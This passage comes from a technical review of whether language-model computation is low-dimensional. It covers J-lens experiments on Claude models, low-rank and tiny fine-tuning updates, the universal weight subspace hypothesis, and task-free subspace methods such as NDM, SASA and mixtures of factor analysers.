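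3. Average the matrices over tokens and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The result is a single matrix, J, for the layer.
4. Multiply J by the model's output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and turns a final activation into logits. Each row of the product is the J-lens vector for one token.

The dot product of an activation with the vector for "spider" estimates how strongly that activation pushes the model toward outputting "spider" at some point. Ranking all tokens by this dot product gives a list of words for the activation. Each token's vector is averaged over many prompts because the gradient on a single prompt also reflects how the concept is used in that prompt.

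In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" brings "spider" to the top of the list in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The answer changed from 8 to 6 when the team swapped the activation's coordinates along the vectors for "spider" and "ant" and left everything perpendicular to both unchanged. On 50 two-step questions like this one, swapping in a random alternative from the same category produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

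### Why the J-space is not a subspace

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, and the J-lens vectors usually span the whole stream. If the J-space contained every linear combination of them, it would usually contain every possible activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define it as the set of points that can be written as a sum of at most k J-lens vectors with nonnegative weights. The sums for each choice of k vectors form a k-dimensional cone, and the J-space is the union of these cones.

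Four J-lens vectors that point from the centre of a room to the corners of its ceiling give a three-dimensional example. With k = 1, the J-space is four rays, and with k = 2 it is six flat wedges, one between each pair of rays. The vectors span all three dimensions of the room, but nearly every point in the room lies outside the wedges. Adding a point on one wedge to a point on another usually gives a point outside all of them, whereas a subspace contains the sum of any two of its points. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens with k = 25 would give almost 10¹⁰⁰ cones.

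The team chose k by counting how many J-lens vectors improve the reconstruction of an activation more than random directions do. In the middle layers the median was about 25, so they typically set k to 25 or less. They also measured how many dimensions the J-lens vectors fill. In roughly the first third of the layers, the vectors occupy only a small subspace, but the word lists there are mostly noise. In the layers where the lists are meaningful, the vectors spread over most of the stream.

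In a response that Anthropic invited, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache note that the J-space is "not even a linear subspace" and that its directions involve the same units that carry the rest of the model's activity (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

### A small share of the variance

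The J-space part of an activation never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained. To find out whether this small part matters, Gurnee and colleagues split representations of single concepts into a J-space part and the rest, and tested each separately.

In the first experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The team computed a vector for each concept by taking the average activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" that concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part of this vector, a sum of 16 J-lens vectors, accounted for a median of 6–7% of its variance. The team then swapped the chosen item for another and checked whether the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs.

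The second experiment used 90 two-step questions. The team represented the unspoken intermediate, such as "spider", by averaging activations over prompts that imply it in different ways. The J-space part held 10–15% of the variance. A trial succeeded if the answer matching the new intermediate became the most likely output.

| What the team exchanged | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
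| J-lens vectors alone | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with J-space coordinates held at their normal values | 0% | 6% |

The team scaled all changes in the naming experiment to the same length. A part with 6–7% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector, so the scaling enlarged the J-space part nearly fourfold relative to the rest. The gap between 59% and 5% therefore shows that J-space directions are far more effective for their length, but not that the small part has more effect than the large one at its natural size. The last row is stronger evidence because it shows that, in these tests, most of the effect of the remaining 85–93% of the variance passes through the J-space.

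The naming experiment is also partly circular, since the lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says. The two-step questions are more informative because the model never says the intermediate. The team also ruled out the possibility that the vector for "spider" simply contains some of the vector for "8". Swapping the intermediate took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of 17% of the network's depth.

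A small component can have a large effect if later layers amplify it. When Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next MLP block, J-lens vectors in the middle layers produced outputs up to about ten times as large as random directions did. Directions that individual neurons write to the residual stream were not amplified in this way. In their commentary, Butlin and colleagues point out that a method based on downstream effects should be expected to find influential vectors. Each vector may be influential for a different reason, so their influence doesn't prove that they belong to a single system.

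### What happens without the J-space

The team also suppressed the J-space as a whole. At every token, across a band of layers, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed the activation's projection onto each. They skipped the vectors for the ten tokens the model was most likely to output next, to avoid just deleting the answer. As in the example with 1,000 features, the directions removed differ from one activation to the next. The team varied the strength of the suppression by changing how many layers it covered.

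Sonnet 4.5 normally scored close to 100% on two-step questions, but close to zero under the heaviest suppression. The effects on other tasks varied widely.

| Effect of suppression on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even at the heaviest setting | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding an answer in a passage, classifying sentiment, judging grammar, picking the odd one out |
| Score fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5 | Trivia questions, translation, summaries, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets, two-step questions |

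The model still wrote fluently. At most positions in ordinary text, suppression affected its next-token prediction much less than its two-step answers. Where the prediction changed, the model tended to predict a generic continuation. For example, it failed to use a botanist's nationality, which it would normally have inferred from the passage.

The results for recall are mixed, although Anthropic's summary of the research lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. Performance held up on multiple-choice knowledge questions but not on trivia questions, where the model has to produce the answer itself. Recognising a fact may need less of the J-space than retrieving one.

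On school maths problems, suppression did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. This fits the earlier point that written results become new input.

Other experiments show that the J-space can be necessary for one use of a piece of information but not for another. In eight passages, the team swapped the J-lens vector of the passage's language with that of another language. With French swapped into a Spanish passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the text in Spanish. A similar test used eleven passages with lines of roughly equal length. Swapping the vectors of numbers in the forties with those of numbers in the sixties changed the model's stated line length from 46 to 65 in one passage, but did not change where the model broke lines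 when continuing the text.

The model must therefore also represent language and line length outside the J-space, in a form it can use to continue a text but apparently not to answer questions about it. Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a divide between flexible and automatic processing, but they cannot predict which side a new task will fall on.

### What the lens misses

The J-lens has one vector per vocabulary token, so it has no single vector for a concept that takes several tokens. "Photosynthesis" shows up only as "phot". The team built an alternative lens for about 12,700 common words, using average activations from passages that lead up to each word. It found intermediate concepts equally well whatever their length, while the J-lens got sharply worse as they grew longer. However, the alternative sometimes shows the answer instead of the intermediate steps.

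The method also works poorly for some kinds of concept. When the team swapped one item for another across several questions, 42 of 48 swaps between countries gave the expected answer, but none of the 48 swaps between number words did. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised the number of expected answers across four categories from 76 to 101 out of 192. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the vectors for number words. In the second case, the J-space's share of the variance would underestimate what the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete, and say they can't make sense of some of its word lists. The lists also don't show how their concepts relate to one another.

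Dehaene and Naccache think the figure of 25 active vectors may be too high as a count of ideas, since several tokens can describe facets of the same thing. The team's tests with lists of 80 words support this. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any one point across all the middle layers combined, and one or two at a single layer. When the words all came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 were present once the model had read the first few, including those it had not yet reached. The model was apparently representing "animal" through many animal names at once. But Butlin and colleagues note that concepts without a token of their own go uncounted, so the figure could also be too low.

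Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and two students tried to replicate the findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. They built a J-lens from 25 prompts, and the results varied by task.

- **Naming an item:** swaps had a weak effect in the expected direction.
- **Several languages and misspelled words:** the results replicated.
- **Two-step facts:** swapping the intermediate worked, but swapping the answer always worked better.
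- **Poetry and arithmetic:** the results did not replicate.

The result on two-step facts is the most relevant here because, if swapping "Paris" works better than swapping "France", the France swap may succeed only because the two vectors are related. The experiment would then no longer show that the model used France as a step. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, and he thinks the failures on poetry and arithmetic may come from experimental error or a weaker model. He is still convinced by the main claim that models store intermediate results in a form the lens can partly read. But he expects the lens's errors to matter more when researchers change activations than when they only read them, because removing an imperfect vector removes only part of the concept.

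### A function without a fixed subspace

In the Claude models, multi-step reasoning depends largely on a small share of the activity at each token, but the directions that carry it change with the subject. To read it, a researcher needs a vector for every word in the vocabulary, even though only about 25 of these vectors matter for any one activation. Low variance and a small number of active directions are therefore not evidence that the reasoning is confined to a small subspace.

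This is consistent with the one- and two-dimensional subspaces that Kean and Boix-Adsera found for syllogisms. In their task, the model answers the same yes-or-no question every time, so it can use the same directions for every prompt. Two-step questions about animals, countries and composers have a different intermediate answer each time, and a fixed subspace would have to represent all of them. It would be useful to check whether the syllogism directions match J-lens vectors for words like "valid".

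Gurnee and colleagues did not search for such a subspace, so their experiments don't show how large it would have to be. Researchers could find out by running the MVS search on two-step questions while increasing the number of possible intermediates from, say, 5 to 500. If the model reasons with a separate direction for each concept, the rank should keep rising, though perhaps more slowly than the number of concepts because the directions can overlap. The number of J-lens vectors active on any one question should stay about the same. If the rank levelled off early, the model would be reusing a small set of directions for many concepts, and the long list of J-lens vectors would make its reasoning look higher-dimensional than it is.

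## Do low-rank weight changes show that computation is low-dimensional?

The last of the four claims is that when a model learns something new, its weights change in only a few directions. The evidence for this is strong in fine-tuning. In one experiment, training 13 numbers raised a model's score on school maths problems by 15 percentage points. But a small change to the weights can redirect a computation that uses the whole network, so the rank of the change is weak evidence of how many dimensions the computation needs.

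### Low-rank updates

Most of a transformer's weights are in matrices that multiply an activation. In a model with d = 4,096, a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

W′ = W + BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, so the update BA has a rank of at most r. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, which makes 8,192 trained numbers, or 0.05% of the original. For an activation x, the output becomes

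W′x = Wx + (a · x)b

The update only adds a multiple of b to the original output.

LoRA grew out of attempts to measure how many directions training needs. In 2018, Chunyuan Li and colleagues restricted training to a small subspace of the weights, a method that *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) writes as

θ = θ₀ + Pv

Here θ is the list of all the network's weights, θ₀ is its starting value, P is a fixed matrix, and v is a much shorter list of numbers. Training adjusts only v. The intrinsic dimension of a training problem is the length of the shortest v that still gives good performance. In 2020, Armen Aghajanyan, Luke Zettlemoyer and Sonal Gupta applied this idea to language models already trained on general text, and argued that a low intrinsic dimension explains why fine-tuning works so well.

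*LoRA* (2021) compared updates of rank 8 and rank 64 trained from the same model. The updates shared their strongest direction but few others, which suggests that the remaining directions contained mostly noise. According to the paper, a small rank should fall short when a model is fine-tuned on a language that was not in its original training data.

### Rank-1 updates for reasoning

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) used rank-1 updates to turn Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct into a reasoning model. They added a separate rank-1 update to each of the seven matrices in each of the model's 64 layers, then trained the updates so that the model imitated 1,000 chains of thought from another model, DeepSeek R1. Together the updates had less than 0.03% as many weights as the model, but they recovered most of the gain from training all the model's weights.

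| Benchmark | Before training | Rank-1 updates | All weights trained | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The AIME figure is the least certain because the test has only 30 problems, so 73% means 8 of 11 extra problems solved.

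These updates are also easier to study than a change to every weight. Each one produces a single number per token, a · x, so 448 numbers describe everything the updates respond to at that token. Ward and colleagues collected the passages where each number was largest and had a language model describe what those passages had in common. About 22% of the 448 directions had one clear meaning, such as the word "Wait" or single-letter variables in mathematics. The share was about the same for the model's own MLP neurons. A sparse autoencoder trained on all 448 numbers gave about 2,000 features, 62% of which had one clear meaning.

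It is less clear what the directions do. Ward and colleagues needed more than 50 times the normal strength to see an effect when steering the model with them, and they call the results inconclusive. Removing groups of updates was more informative. The model still did better than before training without the attention updates, but removing the MLP updates severely impaired it.

### Training 13 numbers

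Even at rank 1, LoRA trains millions of numbers in a model with 8 billion weights. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced this much further with a method they call TinyLoRA. It takes the strongest directions of each existing matrix from a singular value decomposition, W ≈ UΣVᵀ, and recombines them:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

The matrices P₁, P₂ and so on are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on. Many weight matrices can share these numbers, so the total number of trained values can be as low as one.

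Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model attempted each problem several times, and training favoured the attempts that reached the right answer. Accuracy started at 76% and rose by about 4 points with a single trained number, to 91% with 13, and to 95% with 120. When the model instead learned to imitate written solutions, it reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. The team argues that imitation does worse because it requires a model to store incidental details of the wording, whereas a mark of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information per attempt.

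The same model also improved on harder problems after training on a more difficult set.

| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 54.5% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 55.2% |

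Thirteen numbers thus gave about two thirds of the average gain from full training, and 196 gave 87%.

Thirteen numbers stored at 16 bits each take up 26 bytes, about as much as 26 letters of text. That is far too little to hold a method for solving maths problems, so the method must already be in the model. Morris and colleagues also suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training changed only the style, for instance by making the answers longer. Their figures support this. Before training, the model scored 76% on GSM8K in the first experiment and 88.2% in the second, which took its baseline from another team's evaluation. Much of the rise from 76% to 91% may therefore come from adapting to the first experiment's prompt and answer format.

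Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen's original training included similar problems. Larger models needed fewer than smaller ones, as we would expect if they already had more of the required skills.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the small size of these updates to prove limits on how much worse the model will do on new problems than on its training problems. This works because an update that fits into a few bits can't memorise many training problems.

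Qwen2.5-7B has 196 adapted matrices, and each gets its own rank-2 update. The 13 numbers only determine how strong these updates are and how they combine the existing directions, so 13 is not the rank of the change.

### How a small change can redirect a large computation

Suppose a model has two procedures for maths questions. One gives an answer immediately, the other works step by step, and both use all 4,096 dimensions. The model answers immediately if a single coordinate s is negative and works step by step if s is positive. On maths questions s is normally −1, so a rank-1 update that adds 2 to s on these questions makes the model work step by step. This update may raise accuracy a great deal, but the step-by-step procedure still needs all 4,096 dimensions, so no small subspace would pass a retention test.

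Real updates don't have to work like this switch, and their effects can also spread to more directions. A rank-1 update moves every activation along the same line at the layer where it acts. But the next MLP block is nonlinear, so its output can shift in a different direction for each input. And if the update leads the model to write a longer chain of thought, the whole network processes every extra token.

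The direction of the weight change also depends on the training objective. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues trained one model on the same data with six different objectives. Three of them, including plain imitation, changed the weights in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 (1 means the same direction). A fourth, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer better answers to worse ones, changed the weights in a subspace perpendicular to theirs. It was also the most accurate, scoring 93.5% on GSM8K against 87–88%. So the weights don't have to change in one particular subspace, even when the model, task and dataset are fixed.

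A useful subspace of weights can also affect more than one kind of behaviour. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* looked for directions in the weights and activations that control whether a model behaves safely. The subspaces that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour in general, which makes it hard to protect one without affecting the other.

### The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis

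In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make the much broader claim that networks with the same architecture converge to a shared, low-dimensional subspace of weights, largely regardless of their starting weights and training data. The paper's latest version, from October 2026, covers more than 1,200 models.

1. Take the same layer from every model and stack the weights.
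2. Subtract the average.
3. Keep the first few principal components, often 16.
4. Project a model's weights onto these directions, add the average back, and test the rebuilt model.

In the strictest tests, the rebuilt model was not part of the collection that supplied the directions.

| Collection | Starting weights | What the method decomposed | Original score | Rebuilt score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
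| 500 LoRA updates to Mistral-7B | One base model | Rows of the update matrices | 73.7 (text overlap) | 72.3 |
| About 500 Vision Transformers | One base model | Weight matrices | 91.3% | 87.8% |
| 9 ResNet-50 image classifiers | Separate random weights | Small image filters | 81.0% | 77.9% |
| 20 StyleGAN2 image generators | Mostly separate random weights | 3 × 3 image filters | 3.208 (image quality) | 3.204 |

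The first two rows are the largest collections, and each consists of variants of one model. The paper lists the Vision Transformers as fine-tuned versions of vit-base-patch16-224, and the 50 Llama models are fine-tuned too. Soon after the paper came out, the user modeless raised this objection in a Hacker News thread titled *The universal weight subspace hypothesis* (lukeplato, 2025), and asked whether it is surprising that such models resemble one another.

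Earlier work suggests it isn't. *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Fine-tuned Language Models* found that models fine-tuned on the same dataset form a tight cluster, and models fine-tuned on different datasets for the same task form a looser one.

A common starting point also affects step 4. If the method decomposes both the rows and the columns of a matrix, the average it adds back is a full matrix. For fine-tuned versions of one model, that matrix will be close to the original, so the 16 directions only have to describe what fine-tuning changed. The method also leaves out each classifier's final layer, so that layer can stay specific to its task. A useful control would keep the average and the final layer but remove the shared directions. If that model scored almost as well, the directions would contribute little to the result.

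The evidence that the chosen directions matter is better for the Mistral updates, because rebuilding the updates from the leftover directions gave much worse results. But the shared subspace took many updates to find. On new tasks, the rebuilt updates scored 55.8 with directions from 50 other updates, 66.1 with 150, 71.9 with 250 and 72.3 with 450. Each update has rank 16, so 50 of them supply 800 vectors per matrix, which might have been enough to find the subspace if all tasks shared the same 16 directions. Either new tasks keep adding directions, or the estimates from small collections of updates are very noisy.

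Kaushik and colleagues also acknowledge that they decomposed B and A separately, although different pairs can give the same update. For any invertible matrix R,

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A)

The shared directions could therefore reflect how training happens to split the update rather than the update itself.

The models trained from separate random weights are the more relevant test of universality. But in the ResNet-50 experiment, the method decomposed filters, small grids of weights that slide over an image. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights, so the shared subspace lies within a nine-dimensional space. Each rebuilt classifier also keeps its own coefficients for every filter, and a related experiment used 1.3 to 2.1 million such coefficients.

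Filters are also unusual because their coordinates have a fixed meaning. The top-left weight of a filter always applies to the top-left pixel, however the network is initialized. Another Hacker News user, augment_me, argued that this constraint is enough to explain why image filters converge to standard shapes. A transformer's weight matrices have no such fixed coordinates, and the final weights of Schiffman's three small transformers had almost nothing in common.

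One experiment in the revised paper does test full weight matrices from separate random starts, using 20 small networks that each generate one three-dimensional shape. It rebuilt the weights from enough directions to explain 95% of their variance, and the average distance between the generated and true shapes rose from 0.051 to 0.087. Keeping that much variance gives a fairly close copy of any collection of weights, so evidence for a small subspace would have to come from the number of directions needed to reach 95%.

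The paper's theorem doesn't fill this gap, because it states only how accurately one can estimate a shared subspace from a limited number of tasks. Kaushik and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't prove a small one exists. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of using AI to generate network weights, calls the evidence for shared subspaces "still preliminary". The evidence so far supports the claim that fine-tuned versions of one model differ in relatively few directions. No one has yet shown this for large language models trained from separate random starts.

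### Why the steepest directions can mislead

*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) suggested that training in general, not only fine-tuning, may happen mostly in a small subspace. Training lowers the loss, a measure of a network's errors, by moving the weights against the gradient of the loss. The paper found that, after a short period of training, the gradient lies mostly in a small subspace of directions in which the loss curves most sharply, and that this subspace changes only slowly.

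Song and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tested this by restricting training to the sharply curved directions. The loss often stopped falling, according to *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026). It did fall when they removed those directions instead, although the remainder made up a negligible part of the gradient.

An example with two weights, x and y, shows how this can happen. Let the loss be 50x² + y²/2, which is steep along x and nearly flat along y. Its gradient is (100x, y). At the point (0.1, 1), the loss is 1 and the gradient is (10, 1), so 99% of its squared length lies along x. With a step size of 0.02, one step of gradient descent moves the weights to (−0.1, 0.98).

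- Along x, the step crosses the valley and ends equally high on the other side, so this part of the loss stays at 0.5.
- Along y, the step is small but goes steadily downhill, so this part of the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.48.

Keeping only the y part of the step works as well as the full step, while the loss never improves if we keep only the x part. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* gives the same kind of explanation for real networks, which is that a step size can be too large for the steep directions and still suit the flat ones. Most of the gradient can therefore lie in a few directions while the learning happens in others, and principal components can be misleading in the same way.

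Training in a small subspace can still work if the subspace is well chosen. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* compared several subspaces, chosen by how training changes small differences in the starting weights. About 300 dimensions were enough when they came from directions in which training shrinks these differences, but it took about 4,000 when they came from directions in which training leaves the differences almost unchanged. An intrinsic dimension therefore depends on how researchers choose the subspace, as well as on the network and task.

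### Few directions in training, full-rank weights

Even if the weights move in few directions during training, the resulting matrices can have full rank. Yongzhong Xu (2026), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, trained 15 small transformers on three tasks at once: computing x + y, xy and x² + y², all modulo 97. The networks had between 315,000 and 2.2 million weights, and Xu used five strengths of weight decay. All 15 learned to solve unseen problems.

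Xu saved each network's weights at many points during training, treated each saved copy as one long vector, and found the principal components of this path. Projecting the final change in the weights onto two to six components preserved more than 95% of the network's normal accuracy.

Xu then tried to simplify the change in each matrix separately. In the networks with d = 128, keeping only the 64 strongest directions of each change preserved nearly 90% of its squared size, but accuracy fell to between 3% and 87%, depending on the network (guessing gives 1%). Stacking the changes of all the matrices and decomposing them together did no better, with accuracy of at most 11% when half of the components were kept.

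The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of direction. Suppose training moves the weights in a straight line from a matrix W₀ to W₀ + M, where M is a random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The path is one-dimensional, since every point on it is W₀ plus a multiple of M. But the change in the weights, M, has rank 4,096, so this single direction in the space of all weights can alter every direction in the space of activations.

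The small number of path directions is also less surprising than it sounds. The copies saved late in training are close to the final network, so the leading components are bound to contain most of the final change. Each component has as many numbers as the network has weights, so five of them take more space to store than the network itself. The components therefore describe the shape of the path without giving a simpler description of the final network.

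The components also aren't specific to individual problems. Removing any one of the first three components destroyed performance on all three problems. Xu did find directions specific to each problem using the gradients of that problem's loss. Removing ten such directions for addition lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other two problems by less than one point.

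Stronger weight decay made the matrices harder to truncate. In the smallest networks, accuracy at rank 64 fell from 67% with the weakest weight decay to 3.5% with the strongest. Schiffman's cores for modular addition also grew under weight decay, so in both cases the finished network was less compact than the task required. Xu needed earlier copies of the weights to find the few directions of the training path. Most developers publish only the final weights, so researchers who try to break those weights into simpler parts with parameter decomposition usually don't have access to the path.

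## Can subspaces make whole models interpretable?

Finding the subspace for one task is far from interpreting a whole model. ACE and MVS both start from a task a researcher has chosen, and nobody has a list of the tasks a large language model performs. Working through tasks one at a time would also be slow, since an MVS search at 15 depths, with five ranks at each, takes 1.9 million prompts for a single task. More compute would speed up these searches, but it wouldn't help with a behaviour nobody has thought of, because researchers would have no prompts to search with. Schiffman lists a systematic way to scale core extraction as an open problem.

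Even after we find a subspace, we may not know what the network computes with it. Suppose a task depends on one number, z, stored along a single direction. The later layers might double z, square it or use it to look up an answer, and the direction would pass the same retention and ablation tests in all three cases. Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of the number helix has this gap at the step where the model adds the two numbers. Schiffman calls necessity, sufficiency and control "an incomplete vocabulary" for describing a mechanism.

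Researchers have tried two ways around these obstacles. Some divide a layer's activations without choosing a task first, and others decompose the weights, which define the model's computation.

### Perpendicular subspaces without a chosen task

Huang and Hahn rely on many features being mutually exclusive. In their three-dimensional example from earlier, each activation combines one of three features in a horizontal plane with one of two on the vertical line. When we project the activations onto the horizontal plane, they fall on three lines, and each has close neighbours. If we instead divide the space into a vertical plane and a horizontal line, the activations spread out over the vertical plane and their neighbours are farther away. For 1,000 random points, for example, the average distance to the nearest neighbour is 0.0005 on a line of length 1 and 0.016 in a square with sides of length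 1.

Their method, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), searches for the division that brings neighbours closest together.

1. Collect activations from one layer and rotate them with a d × d matrix R.
2. Divide the rotated coordinates into blocks of equal size. Each block is a subspace.
3. Within each block, find every activation's nearest neighbour, using only the coordinates in that block.
4. Adjust R to reduce the average distance to these neighbours.
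5. At intervals, estimate how much the coordinates in one block reveal about those in another. Merge two blocks if the answer exceeds a threshold, and continue until no pair does.

The search needs no labels, task or causal model, and the blocks together fill the whole space. In a toy network that stored two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, NDM recovered the two groups almost perfectly.

Huang and Hahn then applied NDM to GPT-2 Small, where earlier work had identified several pieces of information that the model uses, such as the previous token. They patched one subspace at a time and used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effect was. The coefficient is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if one has nearly all of it, and they consider a value above 0.6 satisfactory. NDM averaged 0.71 over five tests, against 0.56 for clusters of SAE features, 0.38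 for principal components and 0.21 for random directions. The 0.71 may overstate how well NDM works, because they used the same tests to choose its settings. The SAE clusters also scored higher than NDM on two of the five tests before any adjustment for the size or variance of the subspaces.

Many of the subspaces had a recognisable meaning. For one token in layer 4, separate subspaces encoded that token, the previous token, that token's position in the text and the topic.

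The largest models in the experiments were Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. Each prompt contained a false statement, such as "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature", followed by a question about the subject of the prize. Qwen followed the text about 60% of the time and otherwise gave the right answer from memory. It followed the text every time when its activations in one 256-dimensional subspace were replaced with those from a prompt about an invented person, about whom it had no memories. Patching the same subspace had no effect when the patch was meant to disrupt the link to the text instead. Patching a 64-dimensional subspace affected only the use of the text.

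These subspaces are much larger than most of the cores in earlier sections. NDM starts with blocks of at least 32 dimensions, so a variable that needs only one or two has to share its block. Huang and Hahn found no clear meaning for some of the small subspaces. NDM also assumes that meaningful subspaces are perpendicular. It divides a layer into more manageable parts, but we still have to work out what happens inside each one.

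### Groups of directions in a sparse autoencoder

SAEs don't need a chosen task either, but they give each feature a single direction. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, show why this causes trouble when a feature fills a plane or a larger subspace, as the months do. If an SAE can use only one direction at a time, it needs 16 evenly spaced lines to come within 0.1 of every point on a circle of radius 1, and 158 lines to come within 0.01. Two directions would be enough if both could be active at once. In general, they prove that the number of directions grows at least in proportion to

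(t/ε)^((D − k)/k)

Here t is the length of the activation, ε is the permitted error, D is the number of dimensions the feature fills, and k is the number of directions that can be active for it, with k < D.

SAEs are usually trained with a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which extra directions can reduce even when two are enough. To represent the point (3, 4) with two perpendicular directions, an SAE needs strengths of 3 and 4, which add up to 7. A third direction that points at (3, 4) needs a strength of only 5. Training therefore tends to spread one feature over many dictionary entries, which researchers call feature splitting. This argument doesn't apply to newer SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features instead of penalising the sum.

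Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative, SASA, gives each feature a group of directions. For every activation, it computes the coordinates in each group, keeps the few groups whose coordinates are largest overall, and sets the rest to zero. A penalty on each group's singular values lets the group use fewer dimensions than it has available. For layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, they trained a version with 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active at a time. They compared it with three kinds of SAE with the same total number of directions and 120 features active at a time.

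| Measure | SASA | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance preserved by the reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Full absorption of first-letter features (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Average absorption in ten concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy at telling members of a family apart | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy at predicting activity from a written description | 83.2% | 88.4% |

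Absorption means the main features for a property stay weak or inactive because other features represent it instead. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might stay off for "snake" if another feature covers that word. On the concept families, the measure counts a SASA group as one unit but each SAE feature separately, which favours SASA. The next row is a fairer comparison because every method could use at most six directions.

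SASA's reconstructions are slightly less accurate, and its groups are harder to describe in a sentence. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, though each has its own region within the group. In layer 8 of Mistral-7B, the largest model tested, a single group contains all twelve months, arranged in a ring. Removing this group's subspace lowered the probability of a month name from 86% to 41% in places where one was due. The model therefore relies on the subspace but can still often produce a month without it.

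### Different axes in different regions

NDM and SASA use the same directions throughout the activation space. However, the few ways in which neighbouring activations differ may vary from one region to another. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, therefore give each region its own axes. They use a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), a statistical model that approximates an activation as

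x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

μₖ is the centre of region k, the ten columns of Wₖ are the region's axes, and z holds the coordinates along them. Each region is a cloud of points stretched along its axes. Training starts from the centres of ordinary clusters, then adjusts the centres and axes together to make the recorded activations as probable as possible. The team fitted 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions to 100 million activations from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

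One region in Llama covers genres of film and television. Moving an activation towards the region's centre promotes words like "thriller" and "sitcom", and separate axes promote words about fantasy, television series and detective stories. Some regions are narrower, such as one that covers only the word "National" in different contexts. Broad concepts, such as emotions, span several neighbouring regions. In a sample of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, but only 20% shared it with all three.

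Shafran and colleagues tested MFA on *MIB*, using the benchmark's labelled examples to pick out the relevant centres and axes. MFA scored slightly higher than DAS on the continent a place belongs to, by 1.5 percentage points in Gemma and 0.5 in Llama, but 12 and 21 points lower on the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question. When they used only the centres in Gemma, accuracy on multiple choice fell from 80% to 39%, while the results for continents, countries and languages barely changed. The subject of a text therefore seems to determine the region, while a temporary detail like the position of an option appears along the local axes.

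MFA describes each activation briefly, by a region and a position within it. Weighting the parts of this description by their length, the team judged 96% of it interpretable, against 29% for SAEs. But the standards differed, since a position counted as interpretable if the nearest activations shared a theme that distant ones lacked, whereas an SAE feature counted only if its existing description fitted the context. The full catalogue is also long, because a single layer with 8,000 regions has 8,000 centres and 80,000 axes to interpret.

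Moving activations towards a centre steered the models better than SAE features did in most settings, with about twice the median score in Gemma. But naming the topic in the prompt worked better than either.

### Singular directions in the weights

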